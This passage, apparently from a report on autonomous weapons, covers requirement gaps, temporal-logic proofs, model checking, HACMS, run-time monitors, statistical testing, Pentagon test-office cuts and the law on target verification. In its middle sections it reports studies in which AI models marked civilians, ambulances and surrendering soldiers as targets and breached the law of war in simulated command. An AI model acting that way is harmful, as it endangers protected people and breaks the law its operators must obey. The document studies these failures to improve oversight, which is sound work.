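| Missing | It keeps circling while a launcher fires on a town |
| Too late | It dives after another vehicle has taken the launcher's place |
| Stopped too soon | It breaks off the dive and falls on a village |
| Not carried out | A jammed fin sends it elsewhere |

In the late dive, a launcher scores 0.95 and then drives under some trees. While the munition circles, a lorry comes out on the other side. The tracking software treats it as the same vehicle and gives it the launcher's score, so the munition dives on it. The analysis has found a missing requirement, because the original rule required a score of 0.9 but didn't specify how recent the score had to be. Engineers could add that the munition may dive only if the object has matched within the last two seconds and the tracker has not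 lost it since. If the track breaks, the software should discard the score and classify the object again, but it should keep any evidence against attacking, such as a surrender.

Someone should also write down why the limit is two seconds. A lorry moving at 10 metres per second covers 20 metres in that time, which might be the usual gap between vehicles on that road. An officer who later wants to allow ten seconds can see that the lorry could have moved 100 metres. Engineers call this traceability, which means linking each requirement to its reason, the code that carries it out and the tests of that code. They can also use these links to find code that no longer has a purpose, like the Ariane 4 routine that destroyed an Ariane 5.

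The record can include only the reasons people thought of. Boeing gave MCAS its g-force condition because the program was for high-speed manoeuvres, but the condition also happened to protect against a faulty angle sensor. An engineer who read the stated reason before removing the condition could still have missed that protection.

### A rule in temporal logic

Once people have agreed on a rule, engineers can try to prove that the software obeys it. This is formal verification. Suppose the rule is that the weapon never fires unless the object is inside the area, its match score exceeds the threshold, its record is current, time remains and no abort has arrived. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, this becomes:

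G ( fire → inside ∧ match ∧ current ∧ time ∧ ¬aborted )

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "only if", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Each word stands for a condition that is either true or false. For example, "match" could mean a score above 0.9, and "current" could mean that someone reviewed the record in the past 30 days. "Aborted" becomes true when the weapon receives an abort command and stays true even if the radio link fails.

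A weapon that never fires would satisfy this rule, and so would one that ignores an abort halfway through its dive, so engineers also need other kinds of rule. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) uses several patterns that would also suit a weapon. One pattern requires an event to come before another, such as a controller clearing an aircraft before it lands. For a weapon, ¬fire W armed means it cannot fire until someone has armed it. Another pattern sets a deadline, such as the time a pilot has to read back an instruction. The rule G ( abort → F≤1 break-off ) requires the munition to break off within one second of any abort.

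Rules in ordinary language can be much harder to translate. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes a project by Webster and colleagues that checked an autonomous aircraft's control system against the Rules of the Air. Translating the whole rulebook of about 15,000 words was not practical, so they translated a selection, such as the rule that two aircraft meeting head-on must both turn right. A pilot's duty to keep a lookout is vague, but its purpose is to prevent collisions, and "no collision" is easy to write in logic. The duty to avoid excessive civilian harm has no simple substitute, because someone has to judge what is excessive.

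### Searching for a counterexample

A model checker is a program that tests a rule against every state a design can reach. Suppose the weapon's software checks the five conditions, moves to a "ready" stage if they all hold, and then fires. Three stages and five true-or-false conditions give 3 × 2⁵ = 96 possible states. The model checker starts from the initial state and lists every state that could come next, either because the program moves on or because something outside it changes. It repeats this for each new state until there are none left. If it reaches a state that breaks the rule, it prints the path that led there:

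| Step | Stage | Abort received? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checking | No | All five conditions hold |
| 2 | Ready | No | The check succeeds |
| 3 | Ready | Yes | The operator's abort arrives |
| 4 | Firing | Yes | The weapon fires without checking again |

Ordinary tests could easily miss this. If the gap between the check and the shot lasts a hundredth of a second, and the abort arrives at a random time during a one-hour flight, the chance that it falls in the gap is one in 360,000. Kathleen Fisher, an official at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* that testing "can never tell you what the system will never do."

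The remedy is to check and fire in a single step that nothing can interrupt. The model then has 64 possible states, and the model checker finds no way to reach one that breaks the rule. This proves the rule only for the model, so engineers still have to show that the real computer cannot interrupt that step and that an abort does not wait unread in the radio while the program fires. If "fire" means the start of a dive, the one-second rule for breaking off must also hold throughout the dive.

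Each extra true-or-false condition doubles the number of possible states, so 40 conditions give about 1.1 trillion. Model checkers can handle large numbers of states, but engineers still simplify. For example, they can let an image recogniser's "match" output be true or false at any moment instead of modelling the tens of millions of numbers inside it. The proof then holds however badly the recogniser behaves, so it doesn't show whether the recogniser works well.

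### What the proof leaves open

Each condition in the rule is about something the program reads, and the world may be different:

| Condition | What the program reads | What may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the area | An estimated position | Jamming has shifted the estimate |
| Match | A score above 0.9 | The object is a pipe lorry |
| Current record | A recent review date | The reviewer looked at no new evidence |
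| Time remains | An internal clock | The clock has drifted |
| No abort | No abort message | The enemy blocked the message |

The rule does not mention civilians. An engineer could add the condition "no civilian detected", but the proof would then cover only the detector's output, not whether civilians were present. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) shows how far the two can differ. The company asked AI models to mark targets in drone images, most of them computer-generated, and the models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. Many of the models also marked the school in real satellite images of Minab. Vals AI was testing whether models would help, not how accurate they were, so the results give no error rate. But a weapon proven to attack only marked objects could still attack an ambulance if a model had marked it.

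A proof also can't establish that people chose the right rule. If someone had set the threshold at 0.5, or drawn the boundary around the refugee camp, the model checker would have found the same counterexample and verified the same fix. The proof rules out an implementation error in the part engineers modelled, but the specification and the data can still be wrong.

### Proof on real vehicles

The best-known use of proof on military vehicles is HACMS, a DARPA programme begun in 2012 to make them much harder to hack. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that DARPA first gave professional hackers six weeks with the original vehicles. The hackers took over a small quadcopter in flight and shut out its operator. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, they could also have crashed Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can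 fly itself, or sent it anywhere they liked.

The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software and proved that it was free of certain common programming faults that hackers exploit, that the quadcopter would ignore any message without valid credentials, and that any valid message that reached it would eventually take effect. A weapon needs that last property for its abort command, but with a time limit in seconds. The proof also does not cover messages that an enemy jams. The hackers had six more weeks and all the source code, but could not break in.

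In a later test, the researchers gave the hackers full control of the part of the onboard computer that ran the camera. The hackers destroyed the camera software during a flight but could not affect anything the quadcopter needed to fly. They could not get past seL4, a small operating-system core whose designers had proved that it keeps programs apart. In February 2017 the Little Bird flew near Mesa, Arizona, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer, and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls.

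This is strong evidence that proof works on real aircraft, but the proved properties were about hacking and flight, not the choice of targets. Much of the helicopter's software also had no proof. The networking code was ordinary C, and the argument connecting the separate proofs to the security of the whole aircraft was informal. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* reports that the programme also put seL4 on a robot and a heavy transport truck. In 2025, the Air Force planned to try similar tools on past versions of the Reaper drone's software.

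The proofs also rest on assumptions. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) lists some gaps in seL4's proof at that time, including the start-up code and information leaks through timing. Fisher and colleagues give an example of a false assumption from CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) with a proof of correctness. Random tests found bugs in a part of CompCert that the proof did not cover and in CompCert's description of the hardware. In six years of computer time, the tests found no errors in the proven part of the kind they had found in every other compiler.

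The main obstacle to proving software correct used to be the labor required. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, which took two person-years to design and write. Its proof took another 11 person-years and ran to about 480,000 lines. AI has since greatly reduced this labor. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that a language model's mistakes in a proof pose little danger, because a small checking program rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again. The checking program cannot detect that a logically valid rule is bad policy, so the earlier search for missing requirements becomes more important as proofs become easier to produce.

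### Machine-readable rules of engagement

Soldiers usually receive their rules of engagement in prose, and several recent projects have tried to write such rules in a form that software can apply. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses a structured language with exceptions, deadlines and fallbacks. In that style, a rule for a weapon might read:

IF target matches THEN obtain approval WITHIN 10 seconds OTHERWISE hold fire
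UNLESS abort received IN WHICH CASE break off

The useful part is OTHERWISE, because the writer has to decide what happens if the operator doesn't answer.

*Policy Cards* (2025) proposes files of rules that accompany an AI agent. Its example for a military planning assistant forbids the software to attack on its own and sends every target designation to a person. The example shows that the format can express such rules, but it doesn't show that an assistant would follow them. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further, proposing to subject every AI agent, including autonomous weapons, to legal clauses that software evaluates before each action. They would write mission plans in the same way, but they list empirical validation among their open questions.

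Other researchers give the rules to a language model and rely on it to follow them. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a guarded checkpoint with drones and ground robots. For each command, the software searched a collection of rules for the three most similar to the command and gave them to a language model, which planned the response. The same model, with different instructions, then judged the plan. One command, to send everything to the east gate, conflicted with a rule to keep at least one robot or drone at every gate.

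The researchers tried ten commands on four small models. Gemma-2B, the smallest, succeeded with all ten. LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded with eight according to the judge, but with only seven when the researchers required exact compliance with the rules. Qwen-2.5-7B failed the tests of policy limits. Ten commands are far too few to show reliability, since a system that fails 26% of the time would still get ten in a row right about once in 20 attempts. The judge is also the same model as the planner, so it shares the planner's weaknesses. The planner receives only the three rules most similar to the command, so it can miss a rule that matters. A rule such as "never fire after an abort" should apply to every action, whether or not the command resembles it.

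Larger tests measure how well language models know and follow the law of war:

- Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, asked 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81% to 95%.
- Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, asked nine models what to do in 136 situations from real conflicts. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed within the law 92% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 31% of the time.
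- *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) had models command forces in a simulated conflict. Every model attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%.

These tests used different models and measures, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that picking the right rule from a list is easier than following it while trying to win. Li and colleagues also found that small models, and models compressed to fit limited hardware, did much worse, which matters for a weapon that has to carry its own computer. Asking a model to reason step by step reduced the violations. Newer models would probably score higher, but even a score of 92% means the model broke the law in 8% of the situations where a legal limit applied.

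Johns and colleagues count a refusal to answer as a failure because it leaves an officer without advice at a critical moment. That is reasonable for a planning assistant, but if a weapon needs a model's approval before each shot, it should hold fire when the model refuses to answer.

### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor is a simple, separate program that checks fixed conditions during operation. When the complex software proposes an attack, the monitor blocks or aborts it unless the conditions hold. Engineers can prove a few hundred lines of monitor correct even if they can't prove anything useful about the recogniser or language model in the complex software. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a much more ambitious version, an "ethical governor" that would test each lethal action against encoded laws of war.

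In its last phase, HACMS gave the Little Bird a monitor of this kind, a geofence that overrides the other software if the helicopter is about to leave a set area. The researchers proved the geofence correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. In the final demonstration, neither a maintenance worker who loaded malicious software nor a camera preloaded with it could make the helicopter leave its area. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes NASA tools that automate part of this work. They turn requirements written in structured English into temporal logic, and then into monitors that run on a drone in flight.

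A monitor can check only what it can measure. It can easily measure position, speed, time, the age of a record, the loss of the operator's signal and a disagreement between two sensors. It cannot easily measure whether a person is a civilian or whether an attack is worth the harm it will cause. Engineers can sometimes substitute something measurable, such as a rule to abort if a heat sensor detects a person within 50 metres. But the sensor would also detect a launcher's crew, so this rule would stop most attacks on crewed launchers. The monitor also needs its own source of information. If it takes its position from the same satellite receiver as the main program, one jammer can cause errors in both.

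Even a perfect geofence reduces the area in which a weapon can move freely, because it must act before the weapon reaches the boundary. If a munition flies at 50 metres per second, takes one second to respond and needs 200 metres to turn, the geofence must order the turn 250 metres from the edge. In a square area two kilometres wide, that leaves an inner square 1.5 kilometres wide for free movement, or 56% of the area.

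False alarms are another cost. If a monitor checks five conditions, and each wrongly fails in 2% of good attacks, it will stop almost 10% of good attacks (1 − 0.98⁵). Whether that is acceptable depends on the same two costs that set the firing threshold, C1 for a wrongful attack and C2 for a missed target. If q is the share of alarms in which the attack really would have been wrongful, aborting is better when

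q > C2 / (C1 + C2).

If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed launcher, the monitor's alarms are worth acting on as long as more than one in ten is genuine. For a ship's last defence against a missile, a wrongful shot may be the lesser harm. If letting the missile through is 20 times as bad, more than 95% of alarms would have to be genuine. A monitor accurate enough for a loitering munition could therefore stop a ship from firing at a real missile.

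Designers also have to decide what the weapon does after an abort. A drone still circling can fly home or wait. One halfway through its dive has to climb away, explode in the air or steer for empty ground, and it may be too low for any of these. Shutting down in flight can be disastrous, as it was for Ariane 5. A munition's monitor may need a defined last point for a safe abort, and the operator should know before the dive when that point will come.

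## What testing can show about rare errors

A proof can show that a weapon will never fire after an abort, but engineers have to run trials to learn how often its recogniser mistakes a lorry carrying pipes for a launcher. If the weapon makes several mistakes in testing, they can estimate the error rate directly. A weapon that makes none is harder to judge, because its error rate could be zero or too low for the test to reveal.

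### How many clean trials are enough

Let p be the probability that the weapon fails in one trial, for example by attacking the wrong vehicle. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials that a weapon with a rate of p would pass them all only 5% of the time. Statisticians call this 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

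n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is roughly 3/p. The last column below assumes that each trial uses up a munition costing $100,000, which is much less than many missiles cost:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Cost of munitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | $2.9 million |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $30 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $300 million |
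| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $3 billion |

A programme that can afford 30 live firings can therefore show little more than that its weapon fails less than one time in ten. Even that requires every trial to succeed. If one trial fails, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes 473 trials instead of 299. A weapon that fails on average once in 1,000 trials still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299.

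Most trials don't have to destroy anything. Engineers can carry the weapon's camera and software on an ordinary aircraft, fly over traffic and record what the weapon would have attacked. Each trial is much cheaper this way, but the engineers are now counting errors per vehicle instead of per flight. If a munition examines 200 ordinary vehicles per flight, and the army will accept a wrong attack on one flight in 100, the error rate per vehicle must be about 1 in 20,000. Showing that takes about 60,000 vehicles without a mistake, and someone has to establish what each vehicle really was.

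The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To have an 80% chance of showing that its cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles.

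The first of those distances no longer looks out of reach, since Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026. But Waymo accumulated those miles while carrying passengers, and it changed the software during that time. A loitering munition has no peacetime use that would produce a comparable record.

### When a clean record misleads

Suppose testers get 300 clean results by flying past the same ten lorries 30 times each. If the result depends mainly on what a lorry looks like, the repeated passes add almost no evidence. The test then amounts to about ten clean trials, which rule out only failure rates above 26%. Flying once past 300 different lorries would give much stronger evidence.

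Trials also have to resemble the weapon's eventual use. A weapon might attack every pipe lorry it sees and make no other mistakes. If one vehicle in 1,000 near the test range is a pipe lorry, the weapon has a 74% chance of passing 299 trials. In a valley with a pipe factory, where one vehicle in five is a pipe lorry, it would wrongly attack 20% of the vehicles it examined.

An enemy can undermine the calculation more than new terrain can, because an enemy chooses the conditions. A recogniser might fail only when smoke covers one part of the image, which may happen on one ordinary flight in 10,000. An enemy who discovers this can create that smoke on every flight. Armed forces can ask some of their own people to play the enemy and try to fool the weapon. This finds faults that random trials miss, but if the team finds nothing, testers cannot calculate a failure rate from that result, because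 it depends on how inventive the team was.

A software update also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, as Waymo found when an update led its cars to drive past school buses. An army that updated a weapon every month and wanted 299 new trials each time would need 3,588 trials a year. Engineers usually repeat a standard set of tests instead, which catches old faults that have come back but not new faults that nobody has written a test for.

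### Identical weapons and identical mistakes

A thousand copies of a weapon with one faulty parameter contain one error repeated a thousand times. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that this makes their failures different from those of soldiers, who tend to make different mistakes even in the same situation. The point is easier to see with some invented numbers. Suppose that each soldier has a separate 1% chance of firing at the wrong target, and that there is a 1% chance that the weapons' shared target profile is wrong for the place where they are operating:

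| | 1,000 soldiers | 1,000 identical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks on average | 10 | 10 |
| Usual result | About 4 to 16 | None |
| Result about one time in 100 | 18 or more | 1,000 |

A commander who hears that three soldiers have fired at civilians can warn the other 997, but the weapons may all attack before anyone learns of the first mistake. A study that compared only average error rates would find no difference between the soldiers and the weapons.

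Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system could do before a person can correct it, and compares four systems that attack radars, all with the same faulty seeker. A HARM, an American anti-radiation missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong target. A Harpy searches a wide area for hours, but can strike only once. A drone that needs a person's approval for each target might waste one missile before the operator notices the problem. One that needs no approval could keep attacking wrong targets until it runs out of missiles.

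Crews can stop launching Harpies once they learn of a fault, but may be unable to recall those already in the air. If a crew launches one every five minutes and learns of the fault after an hour, it has already launched 12.

Identical copies also complicate the sample-size formula. If testers show the same pipe lorry to 1,000 copies, they have run 1,000 trials of the fins, batteries and cameras, but only one trial of the target profile.

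Soldiers differ from identical software less than the table suggests, because they share orders, training and maps. Any crew that received the Minab target record could have bombed the school. Scharre's argument is stronger for decisions that people make separately on the ground, where one soldier may notice something that another missed. Identical software is also easier to correct after a mistake, because engineers can fix every copy with one update. Before that, an army can limit the damage by launching a few weapons and checking the results before it sends the rest.

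Scharre also doubts that testing can find every such fault. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small faults in complex systems can combine in ways nobody foresaw. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid its indicator light. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed. The operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that it was open.

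Separate tests of the seal, the pumps and the valves would not have revealed this sequence, and a plant has far too many possible combinations of faults to test them all. Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable over a long enough time is weak because it is true of anything with a failure rate above zero. An army can't use it to work out whether to expect one accident a year or one a century.

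### What simulation adds

A simulator can run millions of attacks without using any munitions. Engineers can repeat one attack with slightly different lighting, compare two versions of the software on identical scenes, and test situations too dangerous to stage, such as a crowd running past a launcher.

Engineers can also use simulation to concentrate on rare situations. Suppose a lorry hides a launcher from view at a critical moment on one flight in 10,000. Engineers can simulate that moment 1,000 times, and if the weapon attacks the lorry in 200 of them, this situation causes a wrong attack on about one flight in 50,000. Live trials would take an average of 10,000 flights to produce the situation once. The calculation still requires a realistic estimate of how often the situation occurs.

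Simulation is weakest at finding specification errors, because the people who build the simulation may forget the same things as the people who wrote the target profile. If nobody thought of lorries carrying pipes, ten million simulated flights will contain none. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the simulator leaves out something that would cause one failure in 100 flights. This adds a failure risk of 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, per flight, and more runs cannot remove it, even if every simulated flight succeeds.

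Engineers therefore have to validate the simulator as well as the weapon. They can use the simulator to predict the results of live trials, then run the trials and compare, including some trials that were not used to build or adjust the simulator. Counting failures is a poor way to make this comparison. If the true failure rate is 1%, as the simulator predicts, there is a 61% chance of seeing no failures in 50 live trials, but that chance is still 8% if the true rate is 5%.

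Measuring scores provides more information than counting wrong attacks, because every trial produces a score. If the simulator predicts that a launcher under trees will score 0.93 and the real score is 0.71, engineers have found a problem even though the weapon made no wrong attack. They need to repeat the comparison for new terrain, because a simulator that matches the results in a desert may be badly wrong about wet leaves.

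GAO found that the Pentagon's general testing policies did not fully reflect several leading practices, including repeated rounds of testing and the use of "digital twins", which are virtual copies of real systems. The policies for software and urgent purchases, both faster routes to the field, reflected these practices more fully than those for most large programmes. GAO made 13 recommendations, of which the Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one, according to GAO's summary.

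### What the Pentagon requires before fielding

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires verification, validation and realistic testing for every autonomous weapon it covers, however the military acquires it. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts. They must also show that it completes attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, that it stops or asks the operator for more input.

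The directive doesn't set a numerical threshold for sufficient confidence. It makes a senior research official responsible for developing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and its aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not to prevent them all by never attacking. A single figure for every weapon would make little sense, because the consequences of each kind of mistake differ between a missile interceptor and a drone that hunts vehicles. But without published figures for particular weapons, outsiders can't tell whether a weapon passed 30 trials or 30,000.

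Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials check the test plans before development and the testing itself before fielding, along with a legal review. The directive exempts several kinds of weapons from this review, including supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. The Phalanx fits that description, and a Patriot defending a base probably does too, even though Patriots have shot down friendly aircraft. Exempt weapons still have to go through the tests.

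The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing rules. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. DefenseScoop (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone or would go through it. The public record therefore gives almost no basis for judging how strict the review is.

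After a weapon's first operational tests, the directive also requires testers to check that new software has not weakened critical safety features and to look for new operating states. If an update creates a new path from "hold" to "fire", for instance, the whole weapon may need another operational test. Substantial changes to the algorithms, targets or environment can require a new senior review.

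The directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. Speed is valuable when a target profile turns out to be wrong, because the fault stays in use until it is corrected. But each correction makes earlier test results less relevant, so an army that wants fast updates needs more capacity for testing.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon has cut the staff who oversee operational testing. The armed services run most of these tests themselves, but a separate office under the director of operational test and evaluation approves the plans for major programmes and judges the results. Under the directive, the office also decides how much new testing a changed weapon needs.

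In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to reduce its workforce and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that, as a result, the office went from 89 authorised civilian posts that May to 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, and its list of programmes to oversee fell from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. Even with the shorter list, there were about 3.8 programmes for each civilian post in January, up from 3.0 before the cut.

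These ratios are rough, because they leave out military staff and GAO attributes the shorter list to several factors. The remaining staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Staff who have just lost most of their colleagues have reasons to stress the harm, but the ratios support their complaint about workload. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

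Oversight is especially limited for the "middle tier", a purchasing route that skips some of the usual steps to field weapons sooner. In *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, Scanlon (2026) reports that the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts in February 2026. Some of the office's staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests.

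The Pentagon says the cuts save money, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Terrill also reports that the office had removed all its public reports from its website by August 2026. In a letter that month, two Democratic members of Congress complained that the department had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). In *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, Albon (2025) cites sources who linked the cut partly to the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a proposed missile-defence system. The sources are unnamed, so this is weaker evidence than the staffing figures.

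Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the senior review into law, set criteria for testing, and make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

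The draft would also require weapons to record how they selected targets, and would create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are useful to record because they are more common than disasters, so it takes fewer uses of a weapon to estimate their rate, as long as someone also counts the uses.

### The case for faster fielding

Testing delays a useful weapon, and soldiers may die in the meantime. Suppose drones kill four people a month at a base, and a new counter-drone weapon would prevent half of those deaths. Six more months of testing would lead to 12 more deaths. If the tests had a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 50 people, they would save five lives on average, so the delay would do more harm than good. But if the base were beside an airport, and the fault could bring down an airliner with 200 people on board, the same tests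 would save 20 lives on average.

Deploying a weapon quickly has other advantages. An enemy may change its drones while testers are still examining a weapon designed for the old ones. Use in the field can also reveal conditions that nobody reproduced on a test range, if someone records and investigates the results.

Hegseth has made this case most forcefully for counter-drone weapons. A spokesperson for the task force that coordinates them said the task force would not accept a "slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Under a revised memo of 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use these weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

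Recording the harm caused by delay is sensible, because test officials otherwise have more reason to fear a visible accident than deaths that a weapon could have prevented. But if officials must justify every delay and nobody keeps an equally careful record of faults in weapons they approved early, they will learn to approve weapons too readily. The Senate committee's register could provide that record.

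The pressure for speed extends beyond counter-drone weapons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. A new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach its first stage of readiness by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Bringing these programmes together could help engineers notice when several weapons share a fault, but it could also spread a faulty component to more weapons before anyone finds the problem.

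An army can sometimes field a weapon early without giving it full autonomy. At a remote base, a counter-drone weapon with 30 error-free trials could at first recommend shots to an operator while its software records what it would have done alone. If investigators check 299 varied and independent decisions and find no errors, they have evidence that the error rate at that base is below 1 in 100. The army would still need new evidence before letting the weapon fire by itself near an airport.

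## Whether the law allows judgement to be fixed in advance

Under the law of war, whether an attack is lawful depends on what the people responsible did to check the target and what they could reasonably have known. The law doesn't set a permitted error rate, so an attack isn't lawful just because a weapon picks the wrong vehicle less than once in 100 attempts in trials. Lawyers disagree about whether the people responsible can finish their checks before they activate an autonomous weapon.

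### Verification, doubt and proportionality

The duty to verify targets comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must do everything feasible to check that the intended targets are military objectives, not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection. The duty is also customary law, so it binds states that never joined the treaty.

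"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, which include the risk to soldiers who would have to gather more information. Sari recounts that the drafters rejected an absolute duty to "ensure" that every target is military as unrealistic. An army can therefore hit the wrong building without breaking this rule, though it may have broken it if it skipped an easy check.

A military objective must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. A rocket launcher qualifies by its nature, while a hotel where troops are staying qualifies by its use and normally stops qualifying when they leave.

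Article 50 also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about that person's status. Article 52 has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article defines how much doubt is enough. An official commentary on the Protocol says that even slight doubt obliges an attacker to seek more information. Critics call this unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. The United States requires an honest belief based on more than "mere speculation".

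Sari thinks the required certainty should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a misidentification. This is consistent with the formula for a firing threshold, and it would make using a single threshold of 0.9 for every target hard to defend.

In Sari's view, a weapon that holds fire below a set score applies the doubt rule just as a person would. The legal scholar Damian Copeland, whom Sari cites, objects that a word like "doubt" refers to human thinking. In practice, an ice-cream van could also score 0.95, too high for the weapon to hold fire, even though a person who saw children queuing beside it would have plenty of doubt.

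Proportionality compares expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage, and both depend on the particular target. Striking a launcher beside a clinic is likely to harm more civilians than striking an identical one in an empty field, and destroying a launcher about to fire on a town brings more advantage than destroying one without rockets. Attackers must also count indirect harm they can reasonably foresee, such as a hospital losing power. A numerical casualty limit can't replace this comparison, because it contains no estimate of the advantage.

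### What a person can finish before activation

Sari divides target verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the legal category of the target, and confirming that the thing about to be hit is the thing that was checked. The table applies these tasks, and proportionality, to the search for rocket launchers in a valley:

| Task | Before activation | After activation |
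|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Staff study the valley and its traffic | The camera records a vehicle |
| Assess its reliability | Engineers test the recogniser and an officer sets the threshold | The software scores the image |
| Decide the legal category | A lawyer confirms that enemy launchers are military objectives | Usually nothing |
| Confirm the particular target | Nobody can, because there is no particular target yet | The software treats this vehicle as a launcher |
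| Compare harm with advantage | The commander can judge only the area as a whole | The answer depends on what is near the vehicle |

When a pilot assigns a SPICE-250 bomb to a particular vehicle, people can complete every row before releasing the bomb. A Harpy's crew can settle the legal category of hostile radars, but the weapon has to find the radar.

Courts have also looked at particular targets. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to accept that the character of a zone could make attacks inside it lawful. In another case, about the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, it looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. These rulings support Sari's reading, but they concerned people who had chosen where to fire. The judges therefore did not have to decide when a commander must verify a target that a machine will choose.

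The Danish and Norwegian military manuals add that putting a target on an approved list doesn't complete the duty, because the evidence has to stay current until the attack. By that standard, an approval of the Minab target from before the building became a school would no longer have been valid.

### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the law of war and helps people affected by armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of December 2025, argues as follows:

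1. People must determine whether an attack is lawful, and they cannot delegate that determination to a machine.
2. After activation, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action.
3. People must therefore make every legal determination by the moment of activation, which is also when the attack begins.
4. At that moment they don't know what the weapon will hit, so they must be satisfied that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active.
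5. They can make such a judgement only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

For the third step, the ICRC points to a treaty on landmines that applies several rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine, not when someone steps on it.

The limits in the fifth step would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, warships and tanks. They would also cap the duration, area and number of attacks, and keep the weapons away from civilians and civilian objects. The ICRC wants a treaty to impose these limits and to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people.

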